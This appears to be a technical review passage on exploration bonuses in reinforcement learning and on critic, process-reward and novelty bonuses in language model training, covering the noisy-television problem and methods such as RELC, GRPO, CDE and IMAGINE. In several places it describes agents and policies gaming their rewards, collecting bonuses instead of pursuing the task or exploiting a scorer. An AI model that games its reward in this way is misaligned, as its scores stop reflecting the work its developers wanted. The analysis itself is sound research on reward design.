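# Failure modes of intrinsic motivation carried over to critic-guided language model training

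## Exploration bonuses and language model critics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Many tasks give that reward rarely. A game may award its first points only after hundreds of correct moves, and a program that has never scored has nothing to learn from. Intrinsic motivation methods add a second reward for something that happens more often, such as reaching a place the program has not seen before. The added reward is called the intrinsic reward, or bonus, and the reward that defines the task is called the extrinsic reward, or task reward. The bonus is only meant to help the program learn, but programs in games have sometimes learned to collect it instead of pursuing the goal.

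Some developers now add a similar bonus when they train language models. Reinforcement learning usually scores an answer only once it is complete, so these developers have a second language model, the critic, score individual parts of the output to give earlier guidance. (In older actor-critic algorithms, "critic" means a learned estimate of future reward.) The critic's scores resemble game bonuses closely enough that one group of researchers also calls them "intrinsic". This resemblance raises the question of whether the known failures of game bonuses recur when a critic replaces them.

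### Learning from reward

*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) describes the standard model. An agent, the learning program, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a function from states to the probabilities of each possible action. In a video game, the state is the screen and the actions are the buttons. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the policy is the model itself.

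Training aims to raise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Later rewards often count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps away adds about 0.37 to the return. A value function estimates the expected return from a given state, and many algorithms use it as a baseline. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the baseline predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm of this type, also limits how much a single update can change the policy.

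Learning is hard when the reward is sparse, meaning that it comes rarely or only at the end. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a nine-room map in the game Doom where the agent earned +1 for finding a vest and nothing for anything else. The best route from the farthest room took about 350 steps, and an episode ended after 2,100. An agent that starts by acting at random will hardly ever reach the vest, and until it does, it can't use the reward to tell which actions are better.

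Even after the agent finds the vest, it has a single reward for several hundred actions and no direct indication of which ones helped. This is the credit assignment problem. Language models have it too, since one score for a paragraph doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. A dense reward, which arrives at many steps, helps with both exploration and credit assignment.

### Three kinds of exploration bonus

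Exploration methods add a bonus to the task reward to make it denser. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018), the agent trains on r = e + i, where e is the task reward at a given moment and i is the bonus. Methods differ in how they compute i.

The oldest idea is to count visits. If the agent has taken action a in state s on N(s, a) occasions, the bonus is

i = β / √N(s, a)

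where β sets its size. On the first visit the bonus is β, on the fourth half of that, and on the hundredth a tenth. The square root comes from statistics: the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how much the agent still has to learn about that action. In small environments with a finite list of states this brings mathematical guarantees on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy.

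Counting breaks down on video game screens, because the exact same screen almost never appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen, and compared the probability ρ of a screen before the model had learned from it with the probability ρ′ just afterwards:

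N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises its probability from 2% to 3%, the screen was nearly new and the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196. The researchers tested the bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Most earlier agents had averaged a score close to zero. With the bonus, their agent learned to pass consistently through 15 of the rooms within 50 million frames.

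A second approach rewards surprise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces it to a 1991 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the agent builds a model of its world and earns a reward proportional to that model's prediction error. Pathak's group gave the idea its best-known modern form:

i = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the next state, φ(s′) is a compressed description of it, φ̂(s′) is the description the model predicted, and η is a scaling factor. A second network learns φ by guessing, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent took between them. Leaves moving in the wind do not help with that guess, so φ can omit them, and the agent then earns nothing for failing to predict them. Without this precaution, the bonus would stay high forever on anything random, such as television static. An agent trained on this bonus, with no reward from the game, crossed a significant portion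 of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, also uses a prediction error but changes what the agent has to predict. It starts with a neural network f that has random weights and never changes. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce the output of f on the screens the agent has visited, and the bonus is the remaining error:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

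Predicting the arbitrary output of f is useful because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error marks an unfamiliar screen. The prediction problem contains no randomness, because f always returns the same output for the same screen. The researchers tested the link between error and unfamiliarity on handwritten digits by training the predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. Its error on that digit fell as the number of examples rose. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with this bonus and no task reward found more than half of the level's 24 rooms. With both the bonus and the task reward, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

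All of these bonuses shrink as the agent gains experience. Yuan lists this as a drawback, since the incentive to explore disappears before the agent has finished exploring. But it also helps protect the task objective, because once the agent knows its surroundings, the total reward is almost entirely task reward, and any distortion the bonus caused may fade.

### RELC: a critic's scores as intrinsic reward

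The clearest case of the same construction in language models is RELC (Rewards from Language model Critique). Cao, Shu and colleagues present it in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic* (2024) as a way to address sparse reward and credit assignment in text generation. They call the critic's scores intrinsic rewards and cite the work on curiosity and pseudo-counts as predecessors.

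During training, the policy receives an opening, such as the first four to ten tokens of a film review, and writes a continuation. A separate scoring model reads the finished text and returns one number, the task reward, which is assigned to the final token. The critic also receives the text, at the end of a prompt that defines the task and gives a few worked examples (normally three). For the sentiment task, the prompt instructs the critic to act as a human annotator, mark the shortest phrases that carry positive or negative feeling, and answer "None identified" if there are none. For the summarization task, the prompt also includes the task reward, rescaled to a ten-point range, and instructs the critic to mark fewer flaws the higher the score.

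Each token inside a positive phrase then receives an intrinsic reward of +1, each token inside a negative phrase −1, and every other token 0. RELC combines the two rewards with fixed weights:

r = α₁·r_ex + α₂·r_in

PPO updates the policy on this combined reward. The critic's weights stay frozen throughout training.

The sentence that Cao and colleagues use as their illustration is "The movie boasts breathtaking visuals, but the story falls flat." The scoring model gives it −2. The critic marks "breathtaking visuals" as positive and "story falls flat" as negative. With the weights for this task, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.2, the rewards come out like this:

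| Tokens | Critic's score, per token | Task reward | Combined reward, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie boasts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| breathtaking visuals | +1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| , but the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| story falls flat | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| final full stop | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The experiments used no discounting, so the return at any token is the sum of rewards from there to the end. Without the critic, the return is −2 at every token and doesn't distinguish the praise from the complaint. With the critic, it is −2.2 at "breathtaking" and −2.6 at "story". The separation is imperfect because a return counts everything that follows, so the harmless words "but the" also have a return of −2.6. PPO partly corrects for this by subtracting the value function's estimate of the return at that point.

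The weighted sum does not keep the critic's contribution below the task's. In the sentiment task, the policy wrote at most 20 tokens, so a text in which the critic marked every token as positive would earn a bonus of 4, while the published training curves span task scores from about −0.5 to 3. The prompt includes a request for the shortest possible phrases, which makes this outcome less likely but does not enforce a limit. In detoxification, which aims to avoid abusive text, the task reward lies between 0 and 1 and the critic's stated weight is 0.5, so two flagged tokens can cancel the entire task reward. Cao and colleagues write that the task reward remains the real measure of performance and that they want the critic's feedback to agree with it. As long as the two agree, their relative size matters little.

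The prompts ask the critic to mark only toxic phrases in detoxification and only flaws in summarization. A clean text therefore earns zero from the critic, and the policy has no positive bonus to accumulate. Sentiment is the only one of the three tasks where more marked phrases can increase the reward.

### What RELC achieved

Cao and colleagues tested two arrangements. In the first, the policy was GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, and the critic was the much stronger GPT-3.5. In the second, which they call self-critique, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was both policy and critic. They compared each arrangement with PPO using only the task reward.

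| Task and policy | Measure | PPO, task reward only | RELC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 Large | Positive continuations of negative openings | 54.06% | 59.06% |
| Sentiment, GPT-2 Large | Positive continuations of neutral openings | 93.63% | 95.63% |
| Detoxification, GPT-2 Large | At least one toxic text in 25 continuations | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Detoxification, Llama 2 as its own critic | At least one toxic text in 25 continuations | 12.53% | 3.68% |
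| Summarization, GPT-2 Large | Preference score | 3.25 | 3.88 |
| Summarization, GPT-2 Large | ROUGE-1 | 30.81 | 29.32 |

The preprint of the same work, *Beyond Sparse Rewards* by Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), reports a larger drop in toxicity, from 4.4% to 0.7%. The 4.4% came from a PPO model in earlier research. For the published version, the team ran its own PPO baseline and rescored the older methods with an updated toxicity classifier, so 2.6% against 0.8% is the fairer comparison.

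The weights are similarly uncertain. The main text of the published paper gives α₂, which sets the critic's strength, as 0.2 for sentiment, 0.5 for detoxification and 0.1 for summarization, but the appendix tables list 0.2 for all three.

The summarization result needs some care because the model that produced the preference score also supplied the task reward during training. That model has 6 billion parameters and learned from 92,000 human comparisons of summaries. The rise in preference score from 3.25 to 3.88 shows that the policy got better at getting high scores from the model it trained against. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, fell from 34.78 before any reinforcement learning to 30.81 with PPO and 29.32 with RELC. Cao and colleagues consider ROUGE unreliable, with some justification, since earlier research had found that it agrees with human judges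 less well than the preference score does. But a policy that was exploiting its scorer would also show a rising preference score and a falling independent measure such as ROUGE.

Human ratings provide a check on the preference score, and in this instance the two agreed. Five raters compared summaries of 200 Reddit posts for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. They rated RELC above plain PPO on all four, most clearly on accuracy. The raters agreed with one another reasonably well (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement).

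The gains on detoxification depended on which tokens the critic rewarded, not just on how dense the rewards were. When the team assigned intrinsic rewards to random tokens, keeping the share of rewarded tokens the same, the model learned no better than without a critic. The extra computation needed to run the critic did not explain the gains either, at least for Llama 2 on detoxification, where RELC was still ahead after the same total amount of computation.

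Results were weaker in an appendix experiment that used ROUGE-1 as the task reward, where the critic did not significantly speed up learning on that measure. This is probably because a language model can recognize a factual mistake in a summary but cannot tell which words a hidden reference summary contains. How much a critic helps depends on whether it can detect what the task reward measures.

These results date from 2024 and come from small models and short texts. The policies wrote between 15 and 50 tokens during training, and in each task a reader can point to the offending words. Cao and colleagues note that a critic may help little on problems that are too hard for it, and that a policy's output becomes harder for a frozen critic to judge as the policy improves. Both limits are directly relevant to mathematics and programming, where most of the later work takes place.

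### Step scores and group comparisons

The usual critic for mathematical reasoning is a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the final answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write that PRMs attract interest because language models can reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning, which an outcome score cannot detect.

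Training a PRM requires labels for individual steps. Human annotators can mark each step as right or wrong, but this is expensive. Developers can also have a model complete a partial solution several times and record how often it reaches the right answer. If two of eight completions succeed, the step scores 0.25, or 1 under a cruder rule that gives full credit for any success. Annotators judge the reasoning so far, while the share of successful completions estimates how likely a model is to reach the right answer from that point. A flawed step from which models usually recover therefore gets a low score from annotators and a high one from completions.

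Many reasoning tasks also allow a verifiable reward, which a fixed rule computes without any model, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one. The most common way to train on such rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs a value function, which for language models is typically a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO does without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 of them in DeepSeekMath), and the group's average serves as the baseline:

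A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose one answer out of four is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from that question, which is the sparse reward problem in a new setting.

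The credit assignment problem also recurs in language model training. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward gives every step of an answer the same advantage. Useless steps in a correct answer are therefore reinforced as much as the decisive one, and sound steps in a wrong answer are penalized as much as the mistake that made it wrong. Step-level scores from a critic are an attempt to fix this.

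DeepSeekMath includes a variant that uses scores from a process reward model (PRM). The PRM scores every step of every answer in the group, the algorithm normalizes these scores together, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that point to the end of the answer. The PRM's scores are the only source of reward in this formula, which has no separate term for a correct final answer.

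Both PPO and GRPO usually include a KL penalty. The abbreviation stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the policy's probabilities for the next token with those of a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. In PPO the standard approach subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token:

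r = (score from the reward model) − β · log(π / π_ref)

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the token. GRPO leaves the reward alone and puts the penalty directly into the training objective, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the standard implementation. DeepSeekMath set its coefficient β to 0.04. The purpose is to keep the policy from drifting so far that it finds text which the reward model overrates.

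### Three uses to keep apart

A critic's scores can serve as a bonus that the policy trains on alongside a task reward, as in RELC. This arrangement is the closest to an exploration bonus in a game. It fails when the policy gives up some task reward because the critic's scores outweigh it.

A critic can also be the sole reward, as in the PRM variant of GRPO in DeepSeekMath. Cao and colleagues also tested this setup, and on detoxification the critic alone beat the task reward alone, even as measured by the task reward. This is encouraging for a task in which the critic, GPT-3.5, and the task reward, a toxicity classifier, measure nearly the same thing. When training on a critic alone goes wrong, the failure shows that the critic has exploitable gaps. A separate experiment is needed to test whether a policy would still exploit them if a correct-answer reward were added to the critic's reward.

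Finally, developers can carry the curiosity bonus itself into language model training by rewarding the policy for text that is novel or hard to predict. No critic judges whether the text is good, so we can learn about curiosity in text from problems with this bonus, but very little about critics. Motif is a mixed case from the other direction, since it gives a game-playing agent a bonus learned from a language model's preferences.

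The word "intrinsic" appears in the literature on all of these, and a failure in one of them is easy to cite against another.

### How text differs from a game

Even when a critic serves as an exploration bonus, its environment differs from that of a game bonus. A game may respond unpredictably when an agent presses a button. After a language model appends a token, the next state is always the old text plus that token. Pan and colleagues describe these transitions as deterministic, so the environment adds no randomness for a curiosity bonus to reward. A model that runs code or searches the web is an exception, because it receives text it did not write.

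Deterministic transitions also have a drawback. Every different string is a different state, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of just 20 tokens, so any critic has seen only a tiny fraction of them. As training moves the policy away from the text used to build the reward model, the reward model has to extrapolate. Pan's group connects this with the observation that scores can change considerably when only the wording changes.

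A frozen critic's bonus also does not fade. By the ten-thousandth visit to a state, a count bonus has shrunk to a hundredth of its first value, but RELC's critic gives a phrase the same +1 in the last batch of training as in the first if the surrounding text is the same. Any error the critic makes therefore stays in the objective throughout training, and the objective does not gradually return to the task reward by itself, as it does when a game bonus fades. DeepSeekMath describes an iterative version of its training that periodically retrains the reward model on the policy's new outputs. The scores then change in response to what the policy now writes, not because a text has become familiar.

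Game agents and language models also start training at very different levels of skill. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge begins with no skills and a score near zero. Before reinforcement learning, the DeepSeekMath model already solved 46.8% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, and training raised this to 51.7%. A policy that often succeeds receives task reward from the start, so it depends less on a bonus to find reward. It also has more skill to lose if the bonus misleads it. On the hardest questions, where every answer in a group fails, its situation is closer to the game agent's.

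The KL penalty pulls the policy back toward text that is likely under the reference model, which limits how far a critic's mistakes can lead. The exploration bonuses described above have no counterpart to it. How much the penalty limits those mistakes depends on its size relative to the critic's reward. For the sentiment task, RELC's appendix lists a KL coefficient of 0.1. In the per-token form, a token that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model then incurs a penalty of about 0.23 when the policy uses it, slightly more than the 0.2 the critic gives for a marked token. For detoxification, the coefficient was 0.02, so the penalty for the same shift is about 0.05, compared with a critic's weight of 0.2 or 0.5. Some recent methods drop the penalty altogether, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics.

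## Bonuses that attract the agent to noise

A prediction-error bonus should fade as the agent learns its surroundings, but this happens only where outcomes follow a pattern. Where outcomes are random, the agent keeps mispredicting them no matter how often it visits, so it keeps receiving the bonus. Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves because no two frames are alike.

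### Why the bonus never runs out

Suppose an agent can look at two things. In a corridor there is a lamp that is always on, which counts as 1. On a screen, a fair coin flip decides between 1 and 0 each time the agent looks. The agent predicts each value from the average of what it has seen there, counting its initial guess of 0.5 as one observation. Its bonus is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which on average comes to:

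| Visit | Lamp in the corridor | Coin-flip screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2nd | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 10th | 0.0025 | 0.2725 |
| 100th | 0.000025 | 0.2525 |

A hundred looks at the lamp give a total bonus of about 0.41, and a hundred looks at the screen give about 25.9. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the bonus has full weight, four looks at the screen are worth as much as doing so. The first bonus is 0.25 for both, so its size can't be used to predict this difference.

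The average squared error has two parts:

average error = (mean outcome − prediction)² + variance of the outcome

Experience removes the part of the squared prediction error that comes from the agent's ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), but not the part that comes from randomness in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty), which is 0.25 for a fair coin coded as 0 or 1. Bonuses based on the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome have the same flaw. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) show in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that such a bonus converges to the entropy of the outcome even with unlimited experience. For a fair coin, that is ln 2, or about 0.69 per flip.

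Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that an agent can get stuck in the same way on outcomes that aren't truly random, if its model is too weak to learn the pattern or if it cannot see the information that would explain them.

### The maze with a television

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a 3D maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room farthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned +1 and everything else earned 0. With this reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The team tried two versions of the bonus, representing the screen with either the learned features of Pathak and colleagues or features from a fixed random network.

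They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random, so it could produce an unpredictable picture at will. Learning slowed drastically with both versions of the bonus, although the agent sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently when training ran for long enough.

The team built this test because they had not seen the problem in their experiments on games. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) found the problem occurring naturally in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite on police cars. Each time the car enters or leaves a maze, the banks reappear in random places. An agent that learned only from Pathak's bonus drove in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither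 the positions of the banks nor the explosions. The share of the maze that it covered fell sharply. This failure did not show in its score, which rose because banks occasionally reappeared on top of the car.

In the same game, Jarrett and colleagues tested BYOL-Explore, a more recent curiosity method with superhuman results on hard exploration games. The trap lowered the agent's score even when it also received the game's own reward.

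### Features limited to what the agent controls

The first fix was to exclude irrelevant noise from the bonus. Pathak's features come from a network trained to predict the agent's action, so they can omit leaves moving in the wind. This fix fails when the agent has a remote control for a television. A change of channel is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training favors features that encode what is on the screen.

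Random network distillation still gives a bonus for every random picture, because each one is an unfamiliar input. This happens even though the method's target contains no randomness, which makes it seem safer. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested both methods in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, adding an action that replaced the next screen with random photographs. Both methods did well without that action but were vulnerable when it was available. They concluded that random network distillation can escape a trap with few different pictures but may not escape one with many.

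Jarrett and colleagues compared several kinds of noise in a small maze where the agent received no task reward. With random noise on a quarter of the frames, both random network distillation and BYOL-Explore explored less. When noise appeared only if the agent chose to stand still, the BYOL-Explore agent stood still endlessly, and random network distillation also performed much worse.

### Estimating the noise and removing it

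A more direct repair is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible and subtract it. The aleatoric mapping agents of Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a network with two outputs, a prediction ŝ′ of the next screen and an estimate σ̂² of how far the real screen will scatter around it. Averaged over the pixels, the bonus is

i = (s′ − ŝ′)² − η·σ̂²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. The training objective divides the squared error by σ̂² and adds a penalty that grows with log σ̂². A high noise estimate therefore lowers the objective only where errors stay large.

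In a test with handwritten digits, an image of a 0 always led to an identical image, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error bonus stayed much higher for the random transitions, while the corrected bonus became equal for both. In small grid mazes with a noise-making action, the corrected agent explored almost as much as it did without that action. The researchers acknowledge that the correction's noise estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar data, which a curious agent seeks out.

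Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the noise level. In their example, someone who bets that a die will land on 6 and loses could not have predicted the loss, but anyone who knows the rules can explain it after seeing the roll. Their agent learns a hidden variable that stands for the roll, and the bonus measures the agent's error in reconstructing the outcome when given this variable. A second term stops the variable from carrying information that the agent could have predicted.

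Adding this change to BYOL-Explore restored exploration in every noisy version of the maze. It also helped in Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", a standard test in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action. Without task reward, the original agent stopped making progress almost at once, while the modified one explored most of the rooms.

### Rewarding learning progress

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another solution, rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead of prediction error. An agent watching static does not get better at predicting it, so it receives no reward. However, improvement is hard to measure from noisy observations.

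Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call their version Learning Progress Monitoring. The agent keeps a model that predicts what it will see next and updates it at regular intervals. A second model, g, learns from a record of recent errors how large an error the previous version of the first model would make. The bonus is the difference:

i = g(o, a) − log MSE

Here o is what the agent sees, a is its action, MSE is the mean squared error of the current model, and g(o, a) predicts the logarithm of the previous model's error. Because of the logarithm, the bonus depends on proportional improvement. Halving the error gives a bonus of 0.69 whether it falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.02 to 0.01. For the coin-flip screen, the old and new models soon make equally large errors on average, so the bonus averages about zero.

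The second model is needed because the difference between two individual errors can be negative even when the agent has learned something. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is at least proportional to the information the model has gained, and is zero when the model has gained none.

In the digit test, the bonus for both kinds of transition reached zero after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for aleatoric mapping agents. In a three-room 3D maze the team built, their agent visited an average of 1,434 of the 2,176 positions when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing still brought up a random photograph. It was the best method in both cases, but a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did slightly better without noise.

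Another test used MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. The noisy version added a control that froze the car and returned random observations. The table gives the share of possible combinations of position and speed that each agent visited.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
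| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least, but its lead under noise is uncertain because the averages come from five runs and its results had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Its robustness also came with a tradeoff, since without noise, four of its six competitors explored more than it did (two of them are not in the table).

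*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) starts from a broader aim, which is to reward each step for how much it improves predictions across everything the agent has visited. Recomputing all those errors after every update would be far too expensive. But when the improvements on one transition are added up over the whole of training, the intermediate errors cancel, and only the first error minus the final one remains. The bonus is therefore

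i = e(s, a) − φ(s, a)

where e is the current prediction error and φ is an estimate of the error that will remain once training is complete. For the coin-flip screen, φ should be 0.25. The bonus is then 0.0625 on the second visit and 0.0025 on the hundredth. For the lamp φ is 0, and the bonus stays equal to the error. A second network learns φ during training from the errors that remain after each update. The name of the method refers to this network, which estimates noise and does not judge text.

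The experiment used a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell on the left always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell on the right showed a fresh random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the average prediction error on the learnable half was:

| Bonus | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation on the pattern | 6.84 |
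| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation on the position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 |

Random movement was a strong baseline because the grid had no walls and the agent started on the border between the halves. Even so, four of the bonuses did worse than no bonus. One of them was the simplest form of Schmidhuber's learning progress, which compares the error on a single observation before and after one update. Single errors are too noisy for this, which is why Hou and colleagues predict an average instead. Curiosity-Critic's estimate of the noise came within 5% of the true value by step 400, long before the world model had converged. Its advantage has yet to be tested outside this grid, whereas Learning Progress Monitoring also did well in Atari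 games.

### When the policy produces its own noise

A language model that only writes text is itself a source of randomness, since it draws each token from a probability distribution, even though its environment contains no noisy television. Burda and colleagues warn that an agent that is the source of the randomness can reward itself without making any progress.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes exploration in language model training as coming mainly from this random sampling. Developers adjust the randomness with a temperature setting, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities, or with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many tokens. They can add curiosity and novelty bonuses to encourage exploration more selectively.

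Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting. They converted each solution into a numerical summary, sorted the summaries into cells and counted visits to each cell. Most solutions landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another. They turned to the policy's own surprise at its answer:

B = −(1/T) · Σ log π(token | text so far)

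Here T is the number of tokens and π is the probability the policy gave each one. B is the logarithm of perplexity, a common measure of how unexpected a text is. B is 0.22 if every token had a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 if each had a probability of 0.1.

The bonus for any particular answer runs out, because reinforcing a surprising answer makes it more likely and so less surprising. But the bonus averaged over a policy's own output measures how random its choices are, so a policy that keeps choosing at random keeps earning it. With no other reward, the best policy would give every token the same probability and write gibberish, earning about 10.8 per token with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

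Dai and colleagues recognize that the bonus could encourage surprising answers of low quality, and they limit it in two ways:

reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α·B)

The cap |r|/κ limits the bonus to a fraction of the size of the task reward r, and the weight ω shrinks during training. With κ = 3, ω = 1, and a task reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a correct answer earns at most 1.33 and a wrong one at most −0.67, no matter how random the text is.

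The cap keeps a wrong answer's reward negative, but training can still make that answer more likely. GRPO, which Dai and colleagues used with this bonus, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong and score −0.7, −0.7, −0.9 and −0.9 after the bonus. The mean is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the two more surprising answers receive an advantage of +1 and become more likely. If wrong answers scored 0 instead of −1 before the bonus, the cap would also be 0 and they would earn no bonus.

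Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 48.2% with plain GRPO to 50.6% with a bonus that was strong at first and then removed abruptly. With a bonus that stayed at full strength, the average remained at 48.2%, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 87.3% to 85.1%. The policy's randomness also kept fluctuating. This is what one would expect if a permanent bonus kept drawing the policy toward its own noise, but the evidence is indirect, because the team measured accuracy, entropy and perplexity and did not report how often the model wrote incoherent text.

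Dai and colleagues compared the perplexity of right and wrong answers. Under plain GRPO, wrong answers at first had higher perplexity than right ones, but this gap disappeared as training went on. With the bonus the gap persisted, because the bonus reduces the penalty for hesitant mistakes but not for confident ones. Dai and colleagues consider this an improvement, since the model's confidence is then a better indicator of whether it is right. Wrong answers also kept a high perplexity throughout training, although the benchmark results show no loss of accuracy from this when the bonus was removed in time.

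Their second bonus resembles the fixes used in games. They trained up to 16 value functions on different subsets of the data and rewarded the policy where the estimates disagreed. This disagreement shrinks with experience even if outcomes are random, because all the estimates approach the same average. The disagreement fell steadily during training, and using 16 value functions raised average accuracy under PPO from 46.5% to 48.6%.

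A few very improbable tokens can also dominate a bonus for improbable text. One token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum in B, as much as 62 tokens with a probability of 0.8. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards reasoning steps that the model considers unlikely, but subtracts a penalty to prevent this. The penalty matters more there than in CDE, because the rest of the reward measures whether the model's own reasoning is consistent, not whether it agrees with a known answer.

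### Novelty bonuses for wrong answers

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, adapt random network distillation to whole answers in a method called IMAGINE. The prediction error e for a question and its answer indicates how novel the answer is. Correct answers receive no bonus. For a wrong answer, the bonus is

R = α · (e − e_min)/(e_max − e_min) · γ/(γ + n)

where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest errors in the batch, α is 0.5, γ is 40, and n grows as training proceeds. The rescaling removes the natural fading of the bonus, since the most novel answer in a batch always gets the full amount, even if nothing in the batch is very new. The last factor has to do the fading instead.

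Gao and colleagues add the bonus R after GRPO has computed the advantages, so that it cannot turn a correct answer's positive advantage negative. With one correct answer in a group of five, the correct answer has an advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. The largest possible bonus raises a wrong answer's advantage to 0, so training stops discouraging that answer but does not promote it. If all five answers are wrong and equally well formatted, their advantages start at 0, and the bonus makes the most novel ones more likely. This is deliberate, because the policy would otherwise learn nothing from such questions, but it also means that training could reinforce meaningless novelty.

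Wrong answers in the required format still earned a reward of 0.1, which discourages text that ignores the format but not nonsense within it. But Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the usual means of keeping a policy close to ordinary text, because the penalty lowered accuracy. On Countdown-4, a puzzle in which the model has to combine four numbers into a target, a penalty coefficient of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 38.7% to 17.8%.

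IMAGINE raised accuracy on that puzzle from 38.7% to 47.4%, and on GSM8K, which contains school math problems, from 80.8% to 82.5%. On an easier version of the puzzle, a novelty bonus for all answers raised accuracy from 67.1% to 69.4%. Restricting the bonus to wrong answers raised accuracy to 70.7%, and adding the bonus after the advantages were computed raised it to 71.3%. Results varied by about two points between runs, so the contribution of each safeguard is uncertain.

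Gao and colleagues also report that rewarding novelty token by token severely damaged performance, though they give no figures. They attribute the damage to an imbalance in the data, because every answer contains a short opening but only long answers contain long passages. That would be a different fault from attraction to noise. Answers became longer under IMAGINE, which they interpret as more complex reasoning. The longer answers were more often correct, but the accuracy figures don't measure whether the added text was sensible.

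The original television problem could return when a language model uses tools. A bonus for errors in predicting a program's output would keep rewarding a policy that had learned to print random numbers.

### A critic that scores quality

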